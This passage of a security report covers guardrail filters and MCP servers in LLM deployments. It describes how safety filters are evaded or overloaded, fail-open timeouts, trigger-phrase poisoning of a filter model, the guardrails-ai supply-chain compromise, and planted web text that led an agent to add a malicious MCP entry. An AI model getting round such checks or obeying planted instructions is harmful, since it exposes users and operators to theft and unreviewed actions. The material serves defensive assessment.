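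The team's own system, RouteGuard, has a router that sends each conversation to one or more of five specialists, for areas such as cybersecurity and agent safety. On data from the same sources as its training examples, RouteGuard was barely better than a single model with the same training. The larger version correctly told safe from unsafe 89.2% of the time, against 89.0% for the single model, Qwen3Guard 8B. Training on the right categories made a much bigger difference, raising Qwen3Guard's score from 76.1% to 89.0%.

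Mo and colleagues tested the systems on data from two sources that none of them had trained on. They report F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number. RouteGuard's F1 for spotting unsafe content fell from 91.5 to 66.3 on this data, almost level with the best single model at 66.1. It had a clearer lead in naming the type of harm, scoring 53.1 against 46.4 on one measure.

For the parcel company, the main attraction of specialists would be easier maintenance. It could cover a new threat by training one more specialist and updating the router, without retraining the rest. But the router adds another point of failure, because no specialist checks a message that the router wrongly classifies as harmless.

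### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests find failures only on the examples somebody tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for a mathematical guarantee covering whole regions of possible inputs. Their proof applies only to a classifier's final layer. The earlier layers turn a text into a list of numbers. The final layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher score.

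The researchers collected the lists of numbers that known harmful texts produce and drew a box around them, with a minimum and a maximum for each number. They can easily find the lowest score in the box by using each number's minimum where its weight is positive and its maximum where its weight is negative. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

For example, suppose two numbers have weights 2 and −1, and there is no constant. If the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which converts to a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the guarantee holds. If the second number can go up to 3, the lowest total is −1 and the score is 0.27. The classifier would then treat a point inside the harmful region as harmless, which Kezins and colleagues call a "safety hole" in the box.

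They trained three classifiers for toxic language from the models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and found holes in all three. A hole doesn't necessarily correspond to any text a person could write, and the method can't turn one back into words. But the classifiers also gave scores as low as 0.002 to some of the known harmful texts used to build the regions, so the failures weren't just a product of the geometry.

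A second method replaced the boxes with probability distributions and estimated how much of the harmful region each classifier would flag. With thresholds chosen to balance false positives and false negatives, GPT-2 flagged an estimated 90% of the region, Llama 80% and BERT 55%. But Llama was right 98.5% of the time on an ordinary test of 200 texts and GPT-2 only 80%, so these estimates don't rank the classifiers by quality. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage to 100%, but it then flagged 59 in 100 harmless texts, up from 6.

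The proof shows that a classifier can do well on tests and still have gaps. It doesn't cover the layers that turn text into numbers, or kinds of harm missing from the original examples. None of the three classifiers is a commercial product, so a buyer can't use the results to choose one.

### Choosing test data

The parcel company needs two sets of examples, one harmless and one harmful. The harmless set should come from its own traffic, with customers' details removed, because a filter that works well on general conversation may still wrongly flag a question about shipping kitchen knives. The harmful set should include prompts that have never appeared in a public collection, written by somebody other than the filter's supplier. People should check the labels in both sets.

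The harmful set should also vary in wording and length. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a text without changing its meaning can change guardrail scores, especially with smaller models. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guardrails and found that WildGuard and ShieldGemma collapsed on long inputs, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard held up. If the company also uses the filter on tickets and documents, it should test with whole ones.

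Any fixed test set goes out of date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) followed a filter that the security company Sangfor ran in production from April to June 2026. The researchers picked six threats that the filter had missed and trained six successive versions to deal with them. Attackers who adapt to a particular filter succeed more often than results on fixed test sets suggest.

Estimating the number of attacks from the number of blocks is unreliable because a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the result a lot. In the example, the filter blocks 1.089% of requests. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.89 (the detection rate minus the false-positive rate) correctly gives 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful requests. If the company believed that the false-positive rate was 1.05%, the same calculation would give only about 440. *Catching One in Five*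 (2026) describes an AI checker that reported no defects, and concludes that such a result can't put any limit on the true number without independent human labels.

Random checks of accepted requests won't find many misses either. Only about one in 9,900 accepted requests in the example is harmful, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will probably find none. Reviewers should also look at requests that scored just below the threshold.

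### Reporting uncertainty and retesting

A test report should give counts as well as percentages. If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts, its true detection rate on prompts of that kind could plausibly be from 82% to 95%. With 900 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. Confirming a low false-positive rate takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is 0.05% or less, a test would need about 6,000 harmless messages, with none blocked.

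The report should also explain how it counts cases that the filter refers to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. A referral is useful only if someone is there to read it. Testers should also record which model version answered. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges ran on a different version from the one requested.

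Updating the main model can change how often a filter wrongly blocks harmless prompts, even if the filter itself stays the same. This can happen with *probes*, small classifiers that take the main model's internal activity as input instead of the text. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to block 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the main model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the parcel company would block about 151,000 of every million harmless requests.

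A common quality check would have missed this because it measures whether harmful prompts tend to score higher than harmless ones, and that ranking barely changed. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

The company can fix this by keeping a store of harmless prompts, scoring them again after each update, and moving the threshold until the filter blocks 1% of them. In all nine cases of the study's first phase, this brought the false-positive rate back to its target. The store needs protection, because when Shire and Kim replaced 1% of it with harmful prompts, the reset filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. They also found that someone who controls the update can weaken detection of one type of harm without affecting the checks that use no new labels. A test on labelled harmful prompts of every type did catch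 this, so each retest should include labelled prompts of every type.

### Whether imperfect filters still help

A filter that misses one attack in ten may still be worth having if it makes attacks slow or expensive. There is fairly strong evidence that good safeguards do this. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Against a later version, testers needed 27 hours on average to find a jailbreak that worked on all eight of the test's forbidden questions. More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the newest version turned up one serious weakness but no general jailbreak of this kind.

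Anthropic was testing its own product, but outsiders report similar trends. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system they tested was still vulnerable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimates that its automated toolkit could break two leading models for under $300 each. The toolkit found no general jailbreak for two others, and FAR.AI put the cost for those at more than $14,000. These figures cover all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse, so they don't show how much a filter adds. FAR.AI also warns that a skilled attacker would probably find many more vulnerabilities.

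The cost argument is weaker when attempts are free. If each new attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. If the company suspends the account after three blocks in a row, the chance falls to 27%, provided the attacker can't open another account. But suspension also affects innocent customers. Most of the messages the filter blocks are harmless, and the customer asking about kitchen knives may trigger it every time. A person should review these blocks before the company closes an account.

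Whoever finds a jailbreak can also publish it, and other attackers can then reuse it without any extra work until the company notices and updates the filter. How much protection the delay provides depends on what an attacker could gain by getting past the filter. Several hours of work will deter someone who wants the parcel company's assistant to write something rude, but probably not a thief who expects to steal every customer's address.

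## Checking the guardrail as a piece of software

A guardrail model can judge messages well and still fail as a service. The parcel company's input filter is a program with its own code, settings and third-party packages, and every customer message has to pass through it. If the filter is slow, customers wait. If it stops, the application must handle messages it can no longer check. An attacker who takes over the filter may be able to do much more than approve their own messages.

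### Slow filters and timeouts

The application needs a *timeout*, the longest it will wait for a verdict before it treats the check as failed. If the timeout is too short, ordinary delays count as failures, but if it is too long, customers wait and unfinished requests pile up. Bhavsar recommends in *Implementing AI Guardrails* that a guardrail respond within 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is realistic for a small classifier but not for a guardrail that writes out its reasoning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one of these in *From Shield to Target*. It reviewed the actions of a web-browsing agent and took 1.28 seconds per action even without an attack.

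Three guardrail checks of 100 milliseconds each take 300 milliseconds in sequence but only about 100 in parallel. The tianpan.co post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) recommends running them in parallel. It also warns that companies usually give their filters a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the filters overload first when traffic rises. Load tests should therefore include the filters.

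Some gateways, such as TrueFoundry's, save more time by starting the main model before the input check has finished. This is fine for a chat reply, as long as the application holds the answer back until the check is done. It doesn't work if the filter is meant to keep personal data away from the model provider. The application also needs to wait for the check's result before running any tool the model calls.

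### Failing open or closed

When a check is unavailable, the application can *fail open*, letting requests through, or *fail closed*, refusing them. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, spread evenly, and the filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 86 seconds a day. About 1,000 requests a day will go unchecked if the application fails open, or be refused if it fails closed. If the company requires three filters, and each is independently unavailable 0.1% of the time, at least one will be unavailable for about 3,000 requests a day.

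If one request in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, the 1,000 unchecked requests will include about one attack. The filter in that example missed 100 attacks in a million requests even when it was working. Failing closed would stop one more attack but also turn away about 999 harmless requests, so failing open looks better on these numbers.

But this calculation assumes that outages are unrelated to attacks. An attacker who causes or notices an outage can send every attack while the filter is down. Zhou and colleagues showed that outsiders can cause an outage by planting text that makes a guardrail reason at great length. In their most extreme case, a check took 148 times as long as normal.

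Both policies were tested on a web agent with ten shopping tasks and a 30-second timeout. When the system failed open, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps, 10 of which timed out, and submitted a payment that the guardrail had never reviewed. When the system failed closed, it refused 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks, down from five without an attack. Ten tasks are too few to measure that drop precisely, but the unreviewed payment does show the danger of failing open.

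A company can choose a different policy for each kind of action, so Zhou and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that the attacker wins whichever policy the company picks. A customer who doesn't get an answer can ask again later, but a company that pays a thief may never recover the money.

The parcel company can reasonably fail open for a chat reply about a late delivery, provided the customer-database server returns only the signed-in customer's records. The application should also switch off any tool that changes data until the filter is back. If the company later lets the assistant pay refunds for lost parcels, those payments should fail closed. The application can hold each payment in a queue until the filter recovers or an employee approves it, so an outage only delays an honest customer's refund. Some chat replies should also fail closed because one bad answer could seriously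 hurt someone, as with medical advice.

Many companies have never made this choice, because the product came with a default. The defaults vary:

- Fiddler's guardrail for the LiteLLM gateway has two settings with opposite defaults. It blocks the request if the gateway can't reach the guardrail service, but lets it through if the service is running and one of its internal checks fails.
- Mend's software lets the request continue and doesn't count the failed check as a violation, so a chart of violations would look normal during an outage.
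- TrueFoundry's 2025 documentation also had requests continue by default. Its 2026 documentation lets customers choose what happens after a guardrail error separately from what happens after a violation.
- penserai's gateway treats a timeout, a rate limit and an unreadable verdict as the same kind of error. It refuses the action by default and counts each case.

An assessor who finds a setting called "fail closed" should still test it, since it may cover only one kind of failure.

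### When a filter blocks harmless requests

A *denial-of-service* attack makes a service unavailable to its users. An attacker can do this by getting a filter to block harmless messages. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studied attackers who could add a short text to the template that a user's software wraps around every request. The added text made the filter classify the whole request as harmful.

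An attacker who could examine the inner workings of Llama Guard 3 made it block over 97% of harmless requests in the most successful tests. An attacker who could only send it queries got about 85% blocked when the attack text always went in the same place, and about 51% when its position varied. Under 16% of requests failed on GPT-4o, where the tests covered the model's own refusals instead of a separate filter. The danger depends heavily on the model, and attackers can practise on a filter that anyone can download.

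The attack is harder than it looks from the percentages, because these attackers first needed a way into the template, such as a software flaw or a phishing message. The parcel company could accidentally give attackers an easier way in by checking a customer's question and the related tickets as one block of text. Anyone could then file a ticket that sets off the filter and block every question that brings up that ticket. If the company checked each item separately, the application could drop the ticket and still answer the question.

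Zhang and colleagues tried two published defences. Both weakened the attack, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Their more practical advice is to inspect the system by hand when refusals rise. The parcel company's filter normally blocks about 1.1% of requests, so staff would quickly notice a jump to 97%. They might not notice an attack on one customer, because it would barely change the overall rate. Alerts should therefore also track refusals by customer, template and data source.

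Slowing a filter down can also deny service to people the attacker never targeted. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, four agents shared a guardrail. A single check took more than 12 minutes, and the agents with harmless work waited about two minutes. A more capable guardrail model didn't solve the problem, because stronger models tended to follow the planted text more closely and reason for longer. Separate capacity for important actions, such as refunds, would at least keep a flood of chat messages from delaying them.

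### Reading the verdict

A limit on how much a guardrail can write will stop endless reasoning, but the guardrail may reach the limit before giving a verdict. In one of Zhou and colleagues' systems, the software treated a missing verdict as "unsafe" and blocked the action. In another, the guardrail reached the limit and passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

The application should treat any reply that doesn't exactly match an expected verdict as a failed check, including empty, cut-off and contradictory ones. Searching the reply for a word is unreliable, because a program that looks for "safe" will also find it inside "unsafe", and one that blocks only when it finds "unsafe" will allow an empty reply.

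The application can also attach a correct verdict to the wrong message. The filter should return a request number and a hash of the text it checked, and the application should confirm that both match before it sends the text to the main model. The application should also authenticate the connection to verify that the reply came from the filter. Without these checks, an attacker inside the network could answer in the filter's place or reuse an old approval.

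### The guardrails-ai compromise

Developers often install a filter as a package, which exposes them to attacks on its publisher. One such package is guardrails-ai, an open-source Python library that checks the inputs and outputs of language models. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI.

The attacker had stolen an employee's access token for GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. According to the maintainers' account, summarised in Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, the attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of the project's repositories. These jobs exposed the project's deployment credentials, which the attacker then used to publish the release. PyPI (2025) had already reported attackers altering such jobs to send out the publishing tokens stored with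 them, and GitHub describes the misuse of stolen personal tokens as common.

SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) compared the release with the previous one and found 15 added lines in one file. On Linux machines, these lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's site and ran it. They ran when an application loaded the library, not when somebody installed it, so a security scan that only installed the package in a sealed environment would have missed them. SafeDep couldn't recover the second program. Arctic Wolf says the wider campaign's code stole credentials for pipelines, cloud services and developers' accounts.

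That campaign hit more than 170 packages, including the Mistral package mentioned earlier. The attacker's site displayed a message signed "TeamPCP", the name of the group behind the March compromise of the security scanner Trivy. A signature is easy to fake, but SafeDep also found the site's address in the malicious code of other packages in the campaign, which is better evidence that the attacks were connected. Arctic Wolf also attributes the campaign to TeamPCP.

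Security researchers identified the malicious release within about two hours, according to the maintainers' notice in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026). PyPI then quarantined the whole project. This made the clean versions unavailable too, so the maintainers told users to install version 0.10.0 from GitHub for the time being. A company without its own copy of the library might have been unable to rebuild its application.

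The maintainers saw no requests to their servers from version 0.10.1 and found no evidence in their logs that anyone had taken user data through their systems. This does not mean users' machines were safe, because the malicious code contacted the attacker's site rather than the maintainers' servers.

The maintainers told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to return to 0.10.0 and treat the machine as potentially compromised. Users also had to replace every credential the machine could access and look for unauthorised jobs and repositories in their GitHub accounts, because downgrading removes the 15 malicious lines but not a program they have already downloaded. The maintainers announced that they would cancel all API keys for their hosted services on 13 May. A repaired version, 0.10.2, was available by June, and MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026)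 lists it as safe.

### Why a protective library had full access

A Python library runs inside the program that loads it. A guardrail library, like any other, can therefore read that program's memory and files, use its credentials and open network connections. Safety's *PyPI* (2026) warns that the malicious code in guardrails-ai could do anything the program running it was allowed to do on a machine.

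The parcel company's inventory lists no credentials for the input filter, which is correct as long as the filter runs on its own machine. If a developer instead loads it into the web application as a library, malicious code in the filter can take the application's gateway key and call the MCP servers directly. The company would then have to add the key and the MCP server access to the filter's entry.

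An attacker may not need to publish a malicious version if the filter's code has a flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists two earlier flaws in guardrails-ai. One let a malicious file run code on the computer of anyone who loaded it. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) records that the maintainers fixed it in version 0.5.10, a day before the public disclosure. The other was in the installer for add-on checks, which did not validate a script chosen by the add-on's publisher before running it.

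### Protecting the filter

A filter that runs its own model usually needs no credentials for other systems. If it calls a hosted model, it needs one key, which should be separate from the main model's key and have its own usage limit. Otherwise, heavy chat traffic could use up the shared limit and leave the filter unable to return a result.

The filter should run apart from the application, under an account that can receive text and return a verdict but do little else. Blocking its outgoing connections, except to a supplier it needs, would have stopped version 0.10.1 from fetching its second program. Unlike a library inside the application, a separate service can become unreachable, so the company has to set its timeout and failure policy before it separates the two.

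A build that had pinned guardrails-ai 0.10.0 to its hash would not have picked up 0.10.1. Waiting a few days before adopting any new release would also have avoided it in this case, but a company with this policy needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

The model file needs the same protection as the code. With only 10 doctored training examples, Zhang and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to refuse 57% of harmless requests. With 20, they got it to refuse 78% of requests that contained an innocent-looking trigger phrase. The attacks were much less effective on GPT-4o, which refused 2% and 13% of these requests, respectively. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger phrase, so the company should compare the file's hash with the approved one every time the filter starts. A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was approved.

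Every change to the filter's threshold, failure policy, version or list of covered routes should leave a log entry with the old value, the new value and the name of the person responsible. The filter's administrators shouldn't be able to edit this log. A second person should approve any change that weakens the filter.

To catch a bad change, the company can send two test messages through the live system every few minutes, one that the filter should allow and one that it should block. A wrong verdict on either should raise an alarm. Each input route needs its own tests. For example, uploaded files may bypass the filter that checks chat messages.

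Finally, the company should rehearse an outage in a copy of the system, with realistic traffic and the filters switched on. If it has chosen to fail open for delivery questions and closed for refunds, it should see these results:

| Fault | Delivery question | Refund | What staff should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops | Answer, with no tools that change data | Held | Alarm for failed checks |
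| Filter takes longer than the timeout | Answer, with no tools that change data | Held | Alarm for timeouts |
| Filter returns half a verdict | Answer, with no tools that change data | Held | Alarm for unreadable verdicts |
| Filter blocks everything | Refusal, with a way to reach an employee | Refused or held for an employee | Alarm for the harmless test message |
| Filter allows everything | Normal answer | Paid, until staff stop payments | Alarm for the harmful test message |

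The last fault is the most dangerous because customers notice nothing and the failure policy never takes effect. The application will keep paying refunds until staff spot the fault and stop them, so the rehearsal should measure how long that takes.

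## Checking MCP servers for code flaws, exposure and weak access control

Even a perfect input filter would not protect the parcel company from a coding mistake in one of its MCP servers. These servers query databases, read files and fetch web pages, and an attacker who finds such a mistake may be able to do the same without messaging the assistant. How much the attacker gains depends on whose permissions the server runs with, which depends largely on how it connects to the application.

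### Two ways to connect a server

With STDIO (standard input and output), the application starts the server as a process on its own machine. The two exchange messages through the process's input and output streams, so nobody can reach the server over the network. But the server normally has the same permissions as the application, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises applications to warn users about this. If a developer runs the weather server this way on her laptop, it can read every file she can, including any saved cloud credentials.

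The other way is HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The server then runs independently, often on another machine, under whatever account its operator chose. Callers should present a token showing what they are allowed to do. The server's code has to enforce those limits, because the server's own credentials often permit much more.

A website that a developer visits may be able to use *DNS rebinding* to reach an HTTP server on the developer's own laptop, even though some developers assume such a server is private. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data from another. To get around this, the owner of a malicious site points the site's domain name to the visitor's own machine after the page has loaded, so the browser treats the local server as part of the site.

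The official Python toolkit for building MCP servers did not protect against this by default, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026). The Go toolkit had the same flaw until version 1.4.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34742*. Both flaws affected only servers without a login. The protocol's rules for HTTP connections require servers to check the Origin header, in which a browser names the site that sent the request.

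### Input that becomes a command

Many tools pass their input to another program. Suppose the ticket server searches attachments by pasting the user's search words into a command line. Some characters end one command there and start the next, so someone who includes them in a search could run a second command with the server's permissions. This is called *command injection*. To prevent it, the developer should start the search program directly and pass the words as a separate argument, so that nothing interprets them as a command. The developer must also make sure that the program doesn't treat the words as one of its own options.

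Database queries have a similar weakness. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested lectorium-corpus-mcp, a document-search server that put search text directly into a query. A crafted search produced a much larger response than an ordinary one, so the text had changed the query itself. The maintainer has released a patch. The usual fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer sets the structure in advance and the database treats everything the user sends as a value.

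Development tools need the same checks. MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, accepted unverified input, so attackers could run code on a developer's machine by sending Inspector a crafted message. The NSA cites this flaw (CVE-2025-49596) as an example of a well-known kind of weakness resurfacing in AI software. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, so an assessor should check which version each developer has.

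### Files and addresses that should be out of reach

A server that reads files should usually stay inside one folder. In a *path traversal* attack, the caller requests a name containing `..`, the symbol for the parent folder, to reach files outside the permitted folder. This works if the server adds the name to the folder's path without checking it. Padilla found a less obvious version in servers that send long lists one page at a time. Each page comes with a cursor, a marker that the client returns to get the next page, and callers could alter the cursor to reach other folders.

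The server should work out the file's full path, following any links, before checking that the file is in the allowed folder. Checking only that the text of the file's path starts with the folder's path is not enough, because "tickets-old" also starts with "tickets". If the server's account can read only the allowed folder, a mistake in this check does much less harm.

Web addresses cause a similar problem. In *server-side request forgery*, an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker cannot reach directly. A common target is the metadata service inside a cloud provider's network, which can give temporary credentials to machines that request them.

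Padilla tested epwforge, a document-processing server whose web-fetching tool accepted any address. A request to the metadata service took 11.9 seconds, while other requests took 0.3 seconds, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service. This is weak evidence, since a metadata service normally answers almost at once and a long delay can also mean the connection timed out. Either way, the tool should not have accepted every address, and the fix limited it to approved sites.

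A server restricted to a list of approved sites can still be sent to an internal address. An approved site may redirect it there, or a site's name may resolve to a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends checking every redirect and sending outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. It advises against writing custom address checks, because attackers can write the same address in unusual forms that such checks often miss. Clients need these protections too, since a malicious server can give an internal address as the place to log in.

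### Missing logins and forwarded tokens

If an MCP server doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it can use its tools. A login only identifies the caller, so the server also needs rules for what each caller may do. The NSA says that MCP implementations with a login often do not distinguish between permission to read, create, change and delete. Users of the GitHub MCP server, for example, gave its tools access to all their repositories, so a malicious tool could copy material from a private repository into a public one.

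The parcel company's customer-database server should take the customer's identity from her verified token and ignore any customer number that the model supplies. It should also check that each *handle* belongs to the caller. A handle is an identifier that the server issues for something it stores between calls, such as a half-finished complaint. Without this check, anyone who guesses or steals a handle can continue another customer's complaint.

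Some servers accept a caller's token and forward it unchanged to another service, a practice called *token passthrough* that MCP's rules forbid. If the ticket server did this, the same token would have to work for both the server and the ticket system, so a thief who stole it from one could use it on the other. The ticket system's log could also attribute requests to the wrong program. A token should specify the service it is for (its *audience*), and an MCP server must refuse any token not issued for it.

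Glama's *ADR-005* describes an MCP server that forwarded its callers' tokens to Nextcloud, a file-storage system. To fix this, its developers planned to have each token name both the MCP server and Nextcloud as its audience by default. Operators could instead have the server exchange each incoming token for a new one issued for Nextcloud. The exchange is safer because a stolen token with two audiences gives access to both services.

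A server can also expose access to attackers if it uses one shared identity for all its clients when it logs in to an outside service. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may store that approval and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the attacker gets access without further approval. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask for consent separately for each client and send the login code only to the exact address that client registered.

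### What the July 2026 scan found

Nicolás Padilla, an independent researcher at CobaltoSec, studied how common such flaws are on the public internet. In four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla collected up to 4,110 candidate addresses per scan from eleven sources, including package registries and certificate records. Padilla connected to these addresses, confirmed 640 different MCP servers and ran active tests on 414 of them. The tests led to 68 flaws that Padilla checked by hand and reported to maintainers. Details of 19 were public when the paper appeared, and the others were still under a 90-day embargo.

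Of the 414 audited servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. A server without OAuth can still require an API key or another kind of token. In the scan of 21 July, Padilla found 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) whose tools worked without any credential.

Some servers don't need a login. The Model Context Protocol's introduction to authorisation strongly recommends it for servers that handle users' data or need to record who did what, among other cases. A server that only repeats a public weather forecast does neither. Its operator may still want to limit how often strangers can call it, and should make sure it can't reach anything private.

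The scan also can't show what share of all public servers lack OAuth. Padilla left out servers that demanded a login on first contact, so both percentages are higher than they would be for all public servers. The 640 confirmed servers were only about 3% of the roughly 21,000 found in May using the internet scanner Censys.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that seemed able to run system commands and required no authentication. If correct, this is the paper's most serious finding. But the count is based on the tools' names and descriptions, and a single server can offer many tools. Some operators may also have confined these tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a command can do little damage.

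Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, but only 9 of the 41 rated critical (22%) were gone. A missing server may not have been repaired, since its owner can put the same code online at another address.

Padilla alone built the tools, ran the scans and checked the results, and has not yet measured how often the automated tests are wrong. The 68 hand-checked flaws are good evidence that these mistakes exist in live servers, but the automated counts, such as 38 servers with command injection, are much less certain.

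Vulnerability counts can shrink considerably when the findings are checked. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in the source code of 19,000 MCP servers. A second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent based on a different model, which kept only 438, or about 19%, for people to review.

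### The dispute over STDIO

An application starts an STDIO server with a command, which usually comes from a configuration file. Anthropic's official toolkits run whatever command the application supplies. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the toolkit reports an error, but only after the command has run.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security called this a critical vulnerability in the protocol's design. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says that Anthropic declined to change the design. Anthropic replied that STDIO servers are meant to work this way and that "this design does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, said that application authors have to check input from untrusted sources. Anthropic did add a note to its security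 documentation recommending caution with STDIO.

An attacker gains nothing from this behaviour without some influence over the command, and in normal use the developer writes it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several applications that gave other people this influence:

- Langflow, an AI development tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked and accepted STDIO commands in its settings. A stranger could therefore take over the machine it ran on. OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet, although the tool is designed for local use. It reported the flaw on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers acknowledged it on 18 March.
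- Letta AI's website offered only HTTP connections, but a signed-in user could alter the request and make its servers run an STDIO command.
- Windsurf, an AI code editor, let its AI agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. Instructions planted on a website could get the agent to add a malicious entry, and the editor then ran the command without asking the user.
- Flowise, another AI development tool, permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. This failed because one of the permitted programs could itself run other commands.

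Langflow, Letta AI and Windsurf all let untrusted people or text change a setting that decides which program to run. This supports Anthropic's position, since most programming languages have a function that runs a command and few people would call that a flaw in the language. But several teams making the same mistake suggests that developers don't realise how powerful an MCP setting is. OX Security proposed making developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a toolkit would accept commands built from changing input. Anthropic could have added this with little inconvenience to careful developers, and it would have warned the others.

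The Flowise case is a problem for both sides' arguments. flyingpenguin, whose author has built a competing product, cites it as proof that applications can't solve the problem by filtering commands. But Flowise already had a list of permitted programs, which was one of the safeguards OX Security had suggested. OX Security also made a better proposal, in which developers write each complete command in advance and users can only choose from the list. A user could then pick "weather server" without supplying any part of the command.

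STDIO's behaviour therefore doesn't seem to be a vulnerability in itself, though Anthropic could have made its toolkits safer. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, still sets no limits on the command. The project's security guidance requires applications with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. Whether or not the design is at fault, anyone who can edit an application's MCP configuration can probably run code on its machine, so the company should restrict access to that configuration.

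Some of the affected applications may still be vulnerable. When OX Security published its table of ten affected products, only three had patches. One of the three, the LiteLLM gateway, had let signed-in users run commands through its MCP settings.

The estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is much less certain than the individual cases. According to flyingpenguin, OX Security found 7,374 public servers through the search engine Shodan, so the estimate implies about 26 more servers for each one found. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes the total as an extrapolation, and OX Security's announcement doesn't explain the calculation.

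Even the smaller number seems to be a count of servers with STDIO switched on, and many of them may not let a stranger change the command. OX Security ran commands on six live services. The 150 million downloads in its headline don't measure affected users either, because automated build jobs often download the same package many times. The number of vulnerable installations could still be large, since outsiders can't scan private networks, but nobody has shown that it is close to 200,000. A company can learn more by searching its own code for STDIO servers and checking who can change each command.

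### How the authorisation rules changed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules for HTTP servers have become stricter since 2025, although authorisation has always been optional. The March 2025 authorisation rules covered only HTTP connections. STDIO servers were to take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts.

The June 2025 revision made it harder to use a token at the wrong server. Clients had to name the server they wanted a token for, as Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains. Servers also had to publish the location of their authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. Until then, clients could fall back on standard addresses, according to the identity company Descope. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the official changelog for November, lists support for OpenID Connect Discovery, another common way to find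 the authorisation server.

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol addresses *mix-up attacks* on clients that use many authorisation servers. In these attacks, someone who controls one server tricks a client into sending it a login code issued by a legitimate server, then uses the code. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if the reply to a login request names the authorisation server that issued it, the client must now check that name against the one it expected.

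The check has a gap because authorisation servers are advised but not required to include their name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells clients to continue if the name is missing, unless the server has announced that it always sends one. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

The July revision also forbids clients from reusing their registration credentials with a different authorisation server. It discourages dynamic registration, which lets a client sign itself up automatically, but keeps it for older systems. It also removes sessions, which let a server recognise a client from one request to the next. The Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate (2026) presents this mainly as making servers easier to run. Attackers can no longer steal a session number from an up-to-date server, but they may be able to steal the handles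 that replace it.

Developers still have to make many security decisions themselves. In May 2026 the NSA concluded that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed. It criticised the protocol for not defining how to connect a session to a person's identity, and for giving clients and servers no way to exchange role information. The protocol also didn't require tokens to expire, and it offered only basic guidance on logs, so many servers recorded very little. The NSA added that once users had approved a server, it could often gain new abilities without further approval. The July changelog includes no requirement for roles, token lifetimes, audit logs or renewed approval.

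According to the MCP documentation, as quoted by the NSA, "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The protocol can require a server to check a token, but the server's developers have to decide what each caller may see.

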